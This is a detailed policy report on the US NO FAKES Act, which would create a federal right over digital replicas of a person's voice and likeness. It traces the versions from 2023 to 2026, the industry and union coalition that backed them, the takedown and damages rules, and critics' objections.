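# The industry and union coalition behind Chris Coons's NO FAKES Act

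## How the bill began and who backed it first, 2023–2024

The NO FAKES Act is a bill in the US Congress that would give everyone a federal property right in computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. Its full name is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons of Delaware and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, have sponsored it since 2023 with two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Congress has not passed it. The law firm Manatt counts four versions in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*: a discussion draft in 2023, then bills in 2024, 2025 and May 2026.

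The bill regulates "digital replicas", which are new, computer-generated, highly realistic copies of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. Making or sharing one would require permission from the person copied or from anyone who has acquired the right to give it. Actors, record labels and film studios back the bill, as do technology companies whose products can make or spread such copies. Most of the entertainment backers, along with OpenAI and IBM, had signed on by the end of July 2024.

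### The existing law

American law already gives voices and faces some protection through the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. Only the states grant this right. About half of them have a statute, and nearly all the rest recognize something similar through court decisions, according to *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis* (2024). Sheffner is a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the large film studios. New York passed its statute in 1903, after someone used a woman's picture to advertise flour without asking her. Laws of this kind mostly cover advertising and merchandise, and many exempt films, books and songs. Singers can therefore sue almost anywhere if someone uses a clone of their voice to sell sneakers, but whether they can sue over a new song made with the clone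 depends on the state.

New York in 2020 and Louisiana in 2022 extended their laws to cover digital replicas in films and recordings. Tennessee went furthest with the ELVIS Act of March 2024. It allows a suit against anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorization, and the right can last forever after death if the heirs keep using it commercially. The act exempts parody, criticism and similar uses, but only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects them. Sheffner argued that this clause makes the exemptions nearly worthless, because a court must decide the constitutional question before applying them. The MPA opposed the act, while the record industry took it as a model. Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group, endorsed it and a similar House bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, before the Senate in *Written Remarks for the Record*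 (2024).

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online platforms from most liability for what users post, but it makes an exception for intellectual property law. Courts have split on whether a state right of publicity falls within that exception. *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024), from the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, attributes weak enforcement to this split. A federal right that Congress labels intellectual property would fall within the exception.

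Congress struck a bargain on copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The law gives a platform a safe harbor, or protection from liability, if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint, a procedure known as notice and takedown. The uploader can dispute the removal with a counter-notice, and the material can then return unless the copyright owner sues. Mohr's *SIIA Written Testimony*, given on behalf of a software and information trade group, explains that owners feared mass copying of their works and that platforms would not invest without legal certainty.

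### "Heart on My Sleeve" and the October 2023 draft

In April 2023 "Heart on My Sleeve," a song that imitated a duet by Drake and The Weeknd using AI clones of their voices, appeared on YouTube, Spotify and other services. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens within days before the services took it down. That July Coons opened a Senate hearing on AI and copyright with a parody of "New York, New York" in Frank Sinatra's cloned voice, made with the rights holders' permission.

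The four senators released their discussion draft on October 12, 2023. The announcement from Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill to protect voice* (2023), cited the Drake song as its main example. Under the draft, anyone who produced an unauthorized replica would be liable, as would a platform that hosted one knowing the person depicted had not consented. The right to authorize replicas covered everyone, famous or not, and lasted 70 years after death.

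Early support came from the entertainment industry. Coons's announcement listed no endorsers, but BABL AI's *Bipartisan Group of U.S. Lawmakers Introduce NO FAKES Act* reported immediate praise from the industry. In *NO FAKES Act*, the law professor Justin Hughes names SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the record labels, as the leading proponents. The labels didn't side with the film studios, though both own large catalogues of copyrighted work. Hughes's explanation is that AI recordings already pass for real ones, so music is again the first medium to be hit, as it was when file sharing began. SAG-AFTRA was on strike against the studios when the draft came out, partly over AI.

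### The April 2024 hearing

Coons's subcommittee on intellectual property took up the draft on April 30, 2024. By then, he said, his side had held "literally dozens of meetings" and received hundreds of proposed edits, if not thousands. *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024) records the five questions to which he reduced the feedback: whether the bill should have a takedown procedure like the DMCA's, whether its free-speech exclusions were right, whether 70 years of protection after death was too long, whether the bill should displace similar state laws, and how people with little money could enforce their rights. Tillis encouraged interest groups to cooperate, saying, "If you're not at the table, you're going to be on the table."

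Six witnesses testified. The singer FKA twigs described an AI version of herself that she had built to speak to fans in French, Korean and Japanese. She also described songs online in her voice that she had never made. She wanted the power to allow or refuse such uses of AI.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA asked for consent and payment. During the vote on the contract that ended the 2023 strike, someone circulated a deepfake video in which he appeared to urge members to reject the deal he had negotiated. The video was not commercial, so he wanted the right to cover more than commercial use. He opposed broad exemptions and preferred that judges weigh speech against identity case by case. He also wanted a time limit, perhaps seven years, on any deal in which a living performer signs the right away, and no time limit on the right after death.

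Kyncl, speaking for Warner, wanted an intellectual property right that Section 230 could not block, with real penalties for platforms and AI developers that knowingly helped to violate it. He also asked for two things that went well beyond the draft: consent before anyone trains a model on a person's voice, and public records of training material. He wanted artists to be able to transfer full ownership of the right because labels employ the staff who file takedown complaints, and labels increasingly need rights in an artist's voice to file them.

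Graham Davies represented the Digital Media Association, whose members include Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon and YouTube. His written evidence, *Statement of Graham Davies* (2024), was the most skeptical from any industry witness. "Heart on My Sleeve" was still the best-known case a year later, and the services had removed it quickly without any new law. Davies wanted whoever made the fake to be liable. If services had to be liable too, he wanted that limited to cases where they had actual knowledge of a specific violation and refused to act, and a complaint alone should not count as knowledge. He also objected to the draft's damages of $5,000 per violation. If each transmission was a violation, one upload with many plays could ruin a company. He asked for preemption, a safe harbor and a counter-notice procedure, and he opposed making the right a form of intellectual property.

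Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thought the draft was unconstitutional as written but could be fixed. She also asked for an actual-knowledge requirement, a takedown process and counter-notices.

### The studios' First Amendment objection

The MPA's support depended on the bill being constitutional. In *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*, Sheffner (2024) argued that state publicity laws survive because they regulate advertising, which gets weaker constitutional protection. Films and songs get full protection even when sold for profit, so a replica right that covered them, he argued, would be a different kind of law from those the states have had for a century.

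The bill would also restrict speech based on its content, because it applies according to whose face or voice appears. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional unless the government shows that it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, a test called "strict scrutiny". A federal appeals court had already applied that test to California's right of publicity.

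The only interest Sheffner accepted as possibly compelling was protecting the livelihoods of living performers, whom a studio or label could replace with replicas. He saw no such interest in stopping creative portrayals of public figures or in protecting the dead, who no longer have livelihoods to lose. He also pointed out that American law has never let heirs sue for defamation of a dead relative.

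A broadly drafted bill could threaten the studios' own work. *Forrest Gump* (1994) used digitally altered footage to show Tom Hanks's character talking with Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and the series *For All Mankind* shows John Lennon alive in the 1980s. Neither production needed permission. A law that covered such scenes could be struck down entirely, because the Supreme Court invalidates statutes that restrict a substantial amount of protected speech relative to their legitimate scope. It did this in 2010 to a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty.

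The MPA also did not want to leave judges to decide which uses were allowed. Sheffner argued that a producer who cannot predict the outcome of a lawsuit may drop the scene. A man convicted of murdering his father sued the Lifetime channel under New York's 1903 law over a television film about the case. The law has no exemption for films, and Lifetime took eight years to win. When college athletes sued broadcasters in Tennessee, an explicit exemption for sports broadcasts ended the case early.

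SAG-AFTRA responded that the First Amendment does not always override a performer's rights. It cited *Zacchini* (1977), the only Supreme Court case on the subject, which allowed a human cannonball performer to sue a television station for broadcasting his whole act. Crabtree-Ireland added that a person whose replica says things they do not believe has a speech interest of their own. That is a strong argument against deceptive replicas. *Zacchini* is weaker support, since the station had taken an entire performance and not just a likeness. Neither is a strong argument for restricting a biopic that nobody mistakes for real footage. The MPA had also offered to exclude deceptive uses from the exemptions, so the two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggested.

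### From draft to bill

Senate Judiciary staff then worked through many drafts with the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA and the MPA, and AI companies also took part, according to Hughes. Tillis also sent witnesses written questions about takedown, preemption and licensing. The four senators introduced the bill on July 31, 2024. The main differences appear in the sponsors' summary, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act* (2024), and in a comparison by the publicity-law scholar Jennifer Rothman, *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* (2024).

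| Issue | October 2023 draft | July 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | No procedure | Safe harbor for services that remove a replica after notice |
| Knowledge | A loosely worded standard | Actual knowledge, or deliberate avoidance of it; a notice can supply it |
| Licenses | No limit on length or scope, but the person needs a lawyer or a union | No outright transfer during life; written licenses of up to 10 years that describe the uses |
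| After death | 70 years | 10 years, renewable in five-year steps up to 70 if the right stays in public use |
| State law | States keep their laws | Preemption of new state claims over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works |
| Damages against online services | $5,000 per violation | The same or actual damages, with a $1 million cap for a service that reasonably believed the material was not a replica |

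The July bill adopted several of the MPA's requests. Its definition covers only highly realistic copies, as the MPA had asked. The MPA had also asked the sponsors to replace "dramatization" with "fictionalization" in the exclusion for biographical works, and the bill allows "some degree of fictionalization". The bill adopted almost word for word the MPA's proposed limit on that exclusion, for works that create a "false impression" that the person took part. It also has exclusions for news, commentary, satire and parody, without the "to the extent" wording that the MPA disliked in Tennessee. The studios had also wanted the right confined to living professional performers, but the bill did not include that limit.

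They got only part of what they wanted on preemption. The bill would preserve state laws that existed by January 2, 2025, including the ELVIS Act. It would also preserve state laws on sexual and election-related deepfakes. Coons's office said the bill would largely preempt state law, but Rothman called the preemption "disappointingly limited", which seems the fairer description.

Technology firms gained the knowledge requirement, the takedown safe harbor and the cap on damages. AI developers benefit most from the clause on tools, under which a company that distributes a product capable of making replicas is liable for doing so only if it designed the product primarily for unauthorized ones, the product has little other commercial use, or the company promotes it for that purpose. A general chatbot or image generator should easily avoid liability under this test. Hughes thought the clause far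 too generous because developers would not have to block replicas even of people who had complained to them. The streaming services got less of what they wanted. A complaint could establish knowledge, the right remained intellectual property, and an uploader who wanted material restored had to file a lawsuit within 14 days instead of sending the counter-notice that Davies and Ramsey had wanted. The streaming services' association was not among the endorsers, and YouTube did not endorse the bill until 2025.

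### What the first backers gained

OpenAI and IBM have supported the bill since it was introduced on July 31, 2024. That day's release from Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis introduce bill to protect individuals' voices*, lists both companies as endorsers and quotes an executive from each. In April 2025, The Hollywood Reporter presented OpenAI, alongside YouTube, as new support for the reintroduced bill, but IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators* correctly placed OpenAI among the backers of 2024.

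SAG-AFTRA had already won AI terms from the studios and the major labels, but those contracts bind only the parties that signed them, and the bill would bind everyone else. The bill also waives its licensing rules where a collective bargaining agreement already covers replicas, so the union keeps control of its own deals. Rothman objects to this waiver, arguing that no union should be able to license a member's replica without that member's specific consent. In return, SAG-AFTRA accepted broader written exclusions than it wanted and a right that expires.

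For the RIAA's labels, the bill includes the federal intellectual property right that Kyncl had asked for, and it expressly denies Section 230 protection against claims under that right. It also lets a label with an exclusive contract sue over a fake of its artist without waiting for the artist to sue. The labels gave up a good deal in return: artists cannot transfer the right during their lifetimes, and the bill has no rule on consent for training AI models.

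The Recording Academy, the musicians' organization that awards the Grammys, had less to trade. Its members would gain a national right and a quick way to get fakes removed, and its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., welcomed the "certainty and clarity". The MPA also wanted certainty, but for more defensive reasons. Its studios could check a script against a list of exclusions before spending money on it, and the bill would override much of any future state law modeled on Tennessee's. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, singled out the safeguards for biopics, docudramas, parody and satire when he endorsed the bill.

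In its statement, OpenAI mentioned protecting artists from "improper impersonation" but not the clause on tools. That clause probably made it easy for OpenAI to back a popular cause, since the main legal risk fell on people who make or post fakes and on platforms that ignore complaints. IBM was more open about its reasoning. It supported the bill because the bill "specifically focuses on the interests of individuals" whose voices or images others might copy. A company that sells AI to other businesses has good reason to prefer a law against one harmful use over a law about AI in general.

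Other technology interests saw the bill as a threat. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed it the day it was introduced. *Senators Introduce the NO FAKES Act* (2024), the group's response, warned of crippling liability for social media and cloud services and of lawsuits against AI developers. Six House members introduced a companion bill that September, but neither chamber passed the legislation before the Congress ended.

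## The 2025 text: takedown rules, safe harbors and YouTube's support

Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis reintroduced the bill on April 9, 2025, as S. 1367, and four House members introduced a companion the same day. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) keeps the property right, the limits on licenses and the free-speech exclusions of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024). The sponsors rewrote the rules for platforms and AI tools, mostly in ways that lower what technology companies might owe. YouTube, which had not endorsed the 2024 bill, endorsed this one.

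The sponsors also narrowed what counts as a violation. Producing a replica without consent was enough under the 2024 bill, but under S. 1367 someone has to make the replica available to the public. The summary from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office still lists producing a replica as grounds for liability, which seems to be a leftover from the earlier bill.

### How a takedown would work

The takedown rules apply automatically to sites and apps that mainly show material uploaded by users, such as YouTube and TikTok, and to music services that accept such uploads. App stores, search engines, cloud storage, web hosts and online shops are covered only if they register with the Copyright Office. A search engine that does not register gets no safe harbor, but anyone suing it must prove that it knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Recordings that a commercial supplier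 delivers to a music service do not count as user uploads, so the safe harbor does not cover a fake that arrives through a distributor.

Upload platforms and covered music services must designate an agent to receive complaints and publish the agent's contact details. A platform that fails to do this has, by definition, made no good-faith effort to comply and faces the higher scale of damages.

A complaint must be written and signed. The sender must identify the person copied, say where the platform can find the material, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. A record label can send a complaint about an artist it has under exclusive contract. Senders do not have to attach evidence that the voice is a clone or that the person refused consent.

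These notices matter more than they did under the 2024 bill, which could make a service liable if it learned of a replica by any route. Under S. 1367, an online service is liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, unless it deliberately avoided receiving one. A platform whose staff read about a fake in a newspaper could wait for a complaint before acting. In 2024 the streaming services had asked that a complaint alone not count as knowledge. S. 1367 doesn't grant that, but a clear trigger is still valuable to YouTube, which receives 500 hours of video every minute.

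After a valid notice, the platform must remove the material "as soon as is technically and practically feasible" and promptly tell both the right holder and the uploader. The bill sets no deadline in hours, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on nonconsensual intimate images that President Trump signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours.

Upload platforms and covered music services must also keep matching copies down, using a digital fingerprint, an electronic identifier unique to one piece of material. The 2024 bill required hosts to remove "all instances" of the reported material, but the 2025 duty covers only copies that users upload after the platform processes the notice. Right holders must report older copies separately. Each platform chooses its own fingerprinting technology, and the simplest option is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's data. Trimming one second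 from a song changes its hash, so a platform that used only hashes would miss many copies. The bill does not otherwise require platforms to look for replicas.

Services that opt in have no fingerprint duty, but all except search engines must adopt a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". If such a service fails to close an account, it risks liability only for what that account posted. Oddly, the bill does not require this policy of the big upload platforms, where repeat offenders are most likely to be.

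The sponsors raised the penalty for a knowingly false notice from $5,000 to $25,000, or actual damages if those are higher. A sender who never reviewed the material in good faith is now treated as having knowingly lied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had complained that senders could escape liability under the 2024 bill by denying they knew a claim was false. The change partly answers that complaint. Under the 2025 text, an uploader who wants material restored still has to sue within 14 days, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected to the cost. The sponsors did not add a counter-notice until 2026.

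The 2025 bill also lets right holders ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena ordering a platform to identify whoever posted a replica. The request must include the takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that the right holder will use the name only to protect rights under the act. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge considering whether the complaint has merit.

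### What a platform would owe for one song

Someone might upload a song in a singer's cloned voice to a video platform, and other users might repeatedly upload the same file after the singer's label reports it. Under the 2025 text, the platform would not be liable if it promptly removed the reported copy and the later matches and notified the label and the uploaders.

If the song stays up, a platform that has made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules owes $25,000, however many copies there are. One that has not made that effort owes $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 for the song.

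| Copies or plays after notice | 2025: good-faith effort | 2025: no good-faith effort | 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 150 | $25,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| 10,000 | $25,000 | $750,000 | $50 million |

The 2024 column assumes a platform that took no reasonable steps to remove the song and had no reasonable ground to think it was real. In every case the right holder can instead claim actual losses plus the platform's profits if that total is higher, and a court can add punitive damages for willful violations. Under the 2025 scale, a careless platform owes less than a careful one at the lowest counts. That will rarely matter, because plays count as well as copies, and a single upload could reach the cap after 150 streams.

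The cap removes the danger the streaming services described in 2024, that one popular upload could ruin a company. But the cap applies to each work separately, and the bill does not define "work", so a court would have to decide whether a sped-up version of a song counts as a new work. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, repeated a warning from CCIA that a single service could owe more than $1 billion. To owe that much, a platform would have to leave up 1,334 works at the maximum rate, or more than 40,000 if it had made a good-faith effort.

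The bill is more likely to push platforms to remove lawful material than to bankrupt them. A platform faces no penalty under the bill for taking down a parody, but leaving it up could cost $25,000 and the other side's legal fees if a court decides it was not parody. S. 1367 limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. But a realistic parody is a replica, so that protection would not help a platform that wrongly believed the parody exclusion applied.

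### The test for AI tools

A company is liable for distributing an AI tool only if it designed the tool primarily to make unauthorized replicas of a "specifically identified individual", if the tool has little other commercial use, or if the company markets it for that purpose. An app built to sing in Drake's voice without his permission would meet the first condition, but a general chatbot, image generator or music model would meet none of them, even if some customers used it to copy Drake.

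The 2024 bill had a similar test without the words "specifically identified individual". It shielded developers of general tools only from secondary liability, meaning responsibility for what other people do with a product. The 2025 bill also shields them from direct liability, and it no longer treats producing a replica as a violation. With these changes, OpenAI or Google would face little legal risk if a customer made a fake with one of their general models and posted it somewhere else.

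Under the 2025 text, distributing a tool that fails the test is now a violation in its own right, with damages of $25,000 per product for a company that is not an online service. Right holders can also send takedown notices against such tools, including to registered app stores.

The added words may leave a large gap. At a May 2025 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports described a test of six voice-cloning services. Four had no reasonable technical check that the person being cloned had agreed, and customers only had to click a box. A service that will copy any voice from a short clip is not aimed at anyone in particular, so it seems to pass the bill's test. A court could decide that the "specifically identified individual" is whoever the customer picks, but then the phrase would add almost nothing.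 Brookman wanted heightened duties for developers of tools that people use mostly for harm, but S. 1367 does not create them.

### State laws and union contracts

The preemption clause still blocks most new state claims over replicas in expressive works and leaves existing state laws alone. The 2024 bill preserved all state laws on tools that can make replicas, including future ones. In a change that helps AI developers, S. 1367 preserves only those in force by January 2, 2025.

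As before, the clause protects film studios from new laws modeled on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, while the record labels keep the ELVIS Act itself. Platforms would gain less than YouTube implied when it told senators the bill would replace "a patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks", because existing laws would stay in force.

The exemption for collective bargaining agreements is nearly unchanged. If a union contract "addresses digital replicas", licenses under it are exempt from the bill's ten-year limit and its requirement to describe the intended uses. They are also exempt from the special rules for minors, which limit a license to five years and require a court to approve it. The exemption serves the studios as well as SAG-AFTRA, because studios avoid following two sets of rules for the same actor. The contract does not have to protect performers as well as the bill would, so their protection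 depends heavily on how well the union negotiates.

### How YouTube came to endorse the bill

YouTube announced its support on the day of the reintroduction. It said it had worked closely with the sponsors, the RIAA and the MPA "to push for a shared consensus". Millman and Kilkenny reported in The Hollywood Reporter that Vivien Lewit, YouTube's global head of artists, appeared with the sponsors that day. The heads of the RIAA, the MPA, Warner Music and the Recording Academy also appeared. Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES Act aimed at cracking down on deepfakes reintroduced* also listed Adobe and Amazon as supporters, although the sponsors' published list includes neither.

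YouTube did not disclose which changes it had asked for, but it said it liked a system based on notices because a platform cannot tell from a recording alone whether the singer agreed to the cloning. YouTube already accepted requests to remove AI copies of a person's face or voice, and it was testing tools to help well-known people find them. Its Content ID system, which dates from 2007, fingerprints copyrighted works and scans uploads for matches. Much of S. 1367 would therefore turn YouTube's existing practice into law and make its competitors do the same.

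The RIAA's record labels also compromised, accepting a cap on damages and a rule that platforms are liable only after notice. In return, they got a requirement that platforms keep fakes down and the support of YouTube, the largest video platform, whose opposition could have stalled the bill. The RIAA thanked YouTube for introducing protections "without waiting for new law".

Blackburn's subcommittee on privacy and technology held its hearing on May 21, 2025. Coons said that YouTube had negotiated "with the intention of getting to yes" and that if Google could handle the bill's obligations, other platforms could too. He later asked Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, why the company had made concessions when it could have obstructed the bill. She answered that YouTube has creators as well as users and music partners, and that the bill would let those creators remove fakes from other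 platforms. The exemptions for parody, satire and news had also made YouTube comfortable endorsing it.

In her written testimony (*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2025), Carlos was more direct about Google's interest as an AI developer. She argued that regulation should not penalize companies "merely for providing tools" that have both permitted and forbidden uses, and the tool test in S. 1367 meets that request.

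Mitch Glazier, the RIAA's chief executive, focused on platforms' duty to keep copies of removed material from reappearing. Without it, he said, artists would spend their lives monitoring platforms and sending repeated notices about the same material. He was willing to spare platforms from liability for what users post if they remove it quickly, but he wanted them held liable for material their own employees upload, because they have the knowledge and control to prevent that harm. In his written statement in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Glazier (2025) describes the bill as "targeting only malicious applications" of AI.

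Blackburn asked whether YouTube took hours or days to remove reported replicas, and Carlos did not have the figure. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited a Forbes report that YouTube had promoted more than 100 videos about making deepfake pornography. He also asked whether Google trains AI on music that artists upload. Carlos replied that YouTube shares data for training "in accordance with our agreements". S. 1367, like the 2024 bill, has no rule on training, so it would not change that.

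### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

EFF had opposed the 2024 bill and thought the new one was worse. In June 2025, EFF argued that the new bill would threaten the makers of creative tools, expose anonymous speakers and force "almost every internet gatekeeper" to install filters.

Critics object to filters because of how they have worked for copyright. Existing systems flag two musicians who play the same public-domain piece, or a match of a few seconds, and they cannot determine whether the context makes a use legal. EFF (2025) predicted in a leaflet for creators that platforms would look for partial matches as well as exact ones. Glazier's point about endless notices is the supporters' best reply. *Fact Check* (2026), from the Council for Innovation Promotion, a group that favors strong intellectual property rights, adds that the bill exempts news and satire and penalizes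 false notices. It gives the penalty as $5,000, which is the 2024 figure; the 2025 penalty is higher.

EFF exaggerates what the bill requires. The fingerprint duty covers upload platforms and some music services, not search engines or web hosts, and the definition requires near certainty that a fingerprint will not match different material. Platforms may still choose broader filters, because the bill does nothing to discourage them. The exemptions also don't help much with automated matching, since a fingerprint cannot distinguish a fake posted to deceive from the same clip posted to debunk it.

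EFF also argued that filters would protect the largest companies from new competitors, and suspected that some of those companies accepted the bill for this reason. The Council for Innovation Promotion replied that artists create more when they control their voices and likenesses, which may be true but does not address what compliance would cost a small platform.

EFF acknowledged the bill's limits on which tools it covers but called them "cold comfort", because a right holder could have a tool taken down on an allegation alone. Carlos and Glazier maintained that the bill leaves dual-use tools alone. They are right about lawsuits, where the bill's test for tools is so narrow that it may miss some it ought to cover. EFF's argument is stronger on takedown notices, because a registered app store that receives one can keep its safe harbor by removing the app, without waiting for a court to apply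 the test. The developer would then have to sue. The penalty for false notices may not help, because it does not clearly cover a false claim that a general-purpose tool was designed for cloning.

EFF's last objection was to the subpoena. It argued that people already use a similar procedure in copyright law to unmask their critics, sometimes because the critics had quoted them. A July 2025 letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) also objected to unmasking "without any meaningful judicial process". Nobody mentioned the subpoena at the May hearing. Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation came closest to a reply, telling senators that victims need to be able to sue the people who harm them, and they cannot sue someone they cannot identify. The bill does restrict what the sender may do with the name, and a sender who lied in the notice would owe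 $25,000, but both safeguards take effect only after the platform has handed the name over. Having a judge review the request first would meet most of EFF's objection and would probably delay genuine victims only briefly.

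## The 2026 revision, the committee vote and the blocked Senate votes

Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis introduced their third bill, S. 4591, on May 20, 2026. Twelve other senators joined them, making eight sponsors from each party. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) keeps most of the 2025 bill, including its takedown rules, its damages and the subpoena that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had attacked. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists three changes in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026): a counter-notice for uploaders, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and "technical fixes" for music streaming.

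### How the counter-notice would work

Under the 2025 bill, an uploader who wanted removed material restored had to sue within 14 days. S. 4591 lets the uploader send the platform a counter-notice instead, and leaves the complainant to decide whether to sue. Davies and Ramsey both asked for a counter-notice in 2024, but this one is much harder to use than the DMCA procedure it resembles.

Suppose a comedian posts a realistic fake video of a senator singing, and the senator reports it. The platform removes the video and promptly tells the comedian. To dispute the removal, the comedian must send the platform's designated agent a written counter-notice, signed by hand in front of a notary. It must identify the video and where it appeared, and include an address, a telephone number and an email address.

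The comedian must also state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake because the video is not a digital replica, the senator authorized it, or an exclusion or other legal defense applies. Someone who relies on the parody exclusion must briefly explain why it applies. The comedian must also agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court and accept legal papers from the complainant.

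Even then, the platform does not have to restore the video. If it "opts to" do so, it sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice, waits at least 14 days and puts the video back, unless the complainant files a lawsuit. The bill sets no deadline for restoring the video, and a platform that ignores every counter-notice keeps its safe harbor.

| | Complaint | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Electronic is enough | By hand, before a notary |
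| Perjury | Covers only an agent's authority to act for the right holder | Covers the belief that the removal was a mistake |
| Consent to a court's jurisdiction | Not required | Required |
| Knowing falsehood | $25,000, or actual damages and legal costs if higher | The same |
| Effect | Platform must remove the material to keep its safe harbor | Platform may restore it after at least 14 days |

The DMCA accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice. It also encourages platforms to restore material by protecting those that do so within 10 to 14 business days if the uploader sues over the removal.

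S. 4591 helps uploaders by letting a platform restore a parody through this procedure without losing its safe harbor and risking damages. But platforms have little reason to do this for an uploader with a small audience. An anonymous critic would also have to give the complainant their name and address, the same information that the subpoena is meant to obtain, and a joke about the news may no longer be timely after two weeks.

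### Libraries, researchers and streaming services

The library exemption covers nonprofit libraries and archives whose collections are open to the public or to outside researchers. They must have trained staff, a public service mission and lawfully acquired collections. Accredited nonprofit schools and universities are exempt for activities with no commercial purpose, as are their employees when doing their jobs.

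Blackburn's office describes this as an exemption for "research institutions", which is broader than the text. An independent researcher who publishes a collection of deepfakes, or a nonprofit laboratory without accreditation, would have to rely on the bill's general exclusion for scholarship.

The streaming provisions come close to what Davies requested in 2024. Services such as Spotify get most of their music from labels and distributors, and for that music they fall outside the bill's definition of an online service. They are liable only if they know a replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. They are not liable if they remove the recording as soon as feasible after learning of it.

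A service that leaves the recording up would owe $25,000 for the work, however many times people played it, or actual damages and profits if those are higher. The distributor that supplied the fake can also be liable. Using a voluntary tool to remove fakes does not by itself give a service knowledge of a violation, so looking for fakes does not increase its risk. The bill doesn't settle whether a complaint alone gives a service knowledge, though Davies had wanted Congress to specify that it does not.

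### The new supporters

The May 2026 endorsement list includes TikTok, the AFL-CIO, RAINN, Getty Images and the American Medical Association, none of which were part of the original entertainment coalition. Under the bill, TikTok would have the same duties as YouTube, including blocking matching copies, and the same protection from claims before it receives a notice. TikTok praised the bill as "a clear, federal standard".

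The bill lets an "aggregator of visual and audiovisual works for licensing" opt into the safe harbor, and Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, fits that description well. Getty's statement stressed the photographers and filmmakers who make a living from licensing.

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, wanted performers to have a remedy for the "digital misappropriation of their labor". It says in its statement that the bill would hold "those who produce unauthorized digital likenesses" liable, but the sponsors dropped liability for production alone in 2025. Under S. 4591, a studio that made a replica of an actor and never released it would not violate the act.

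RAINN, which works against sexual violence, wanted survivors to be able to hold platforms accountable for intimate images. The bill would let survivors sue for damages, and its exclusions for satire, news and other speech do not apply to sexually explicit replicas. The American Medical Association worried about fake doctors promoting dangerous treatments. The two groups let the sponsors point to victims who were not famous or in show business, and neither group had a catalogue or platform to protect.

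Some of the support was conditional. Spotify said the revision put "meaningful guardrails in place" but that "there is still work to do". Davies, for the Digital Media Association, welcomed the changes for streaming but said that "outstanding issues" remained. Blackburn's office published both statements but did not list either organization as an endorser. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists Spotify among the companies endorsing the bill, which slightly overstates Spotify's position. Spotify supported a federal standard and thought this text was an improvement.

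The RIAA also claimed the support of "free speech advocates". Several endorsers, such as the Authors Guild, have an interest in free expression, but no organization on the senators' list exists mainly to defend it.

### The lobbying campaign

Artists had been urging Congress in person to pass the bill. The country singer Martina McBride appeared at the May 2025 hearing, which the RIAA publicized in *Country Music Icon Martina McBride Appears Before Senate* (2025). In April 2026 the Recording Academy brought musicians to Congress for its annual advocacy day, and its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., said their stories came "at a crucial time" for the bill.

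SAG-AFTRA members also endorsed the bill in an open letter, which had more than 16,000 signatures by June 16, two days before the committee vote, according to Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (2026). The letter showed how many performers cared about the issue, which the union's endorsement alone could not.

In a May release, the RIAA said that 92% of Americans were "concerned about the impact of AI deepfakes on our neighbors and culture". In *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors* (2026), its release on the committee vote, it said the same share worried about "authenticity, society and culture". The RIAA did not name the pollster or give the question in either release. Even if accurate, the figure measures concern about deepfakes, not support for this bill. The RIAA also said the polling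 found "near total support" for a federal law, but gave no percentage.

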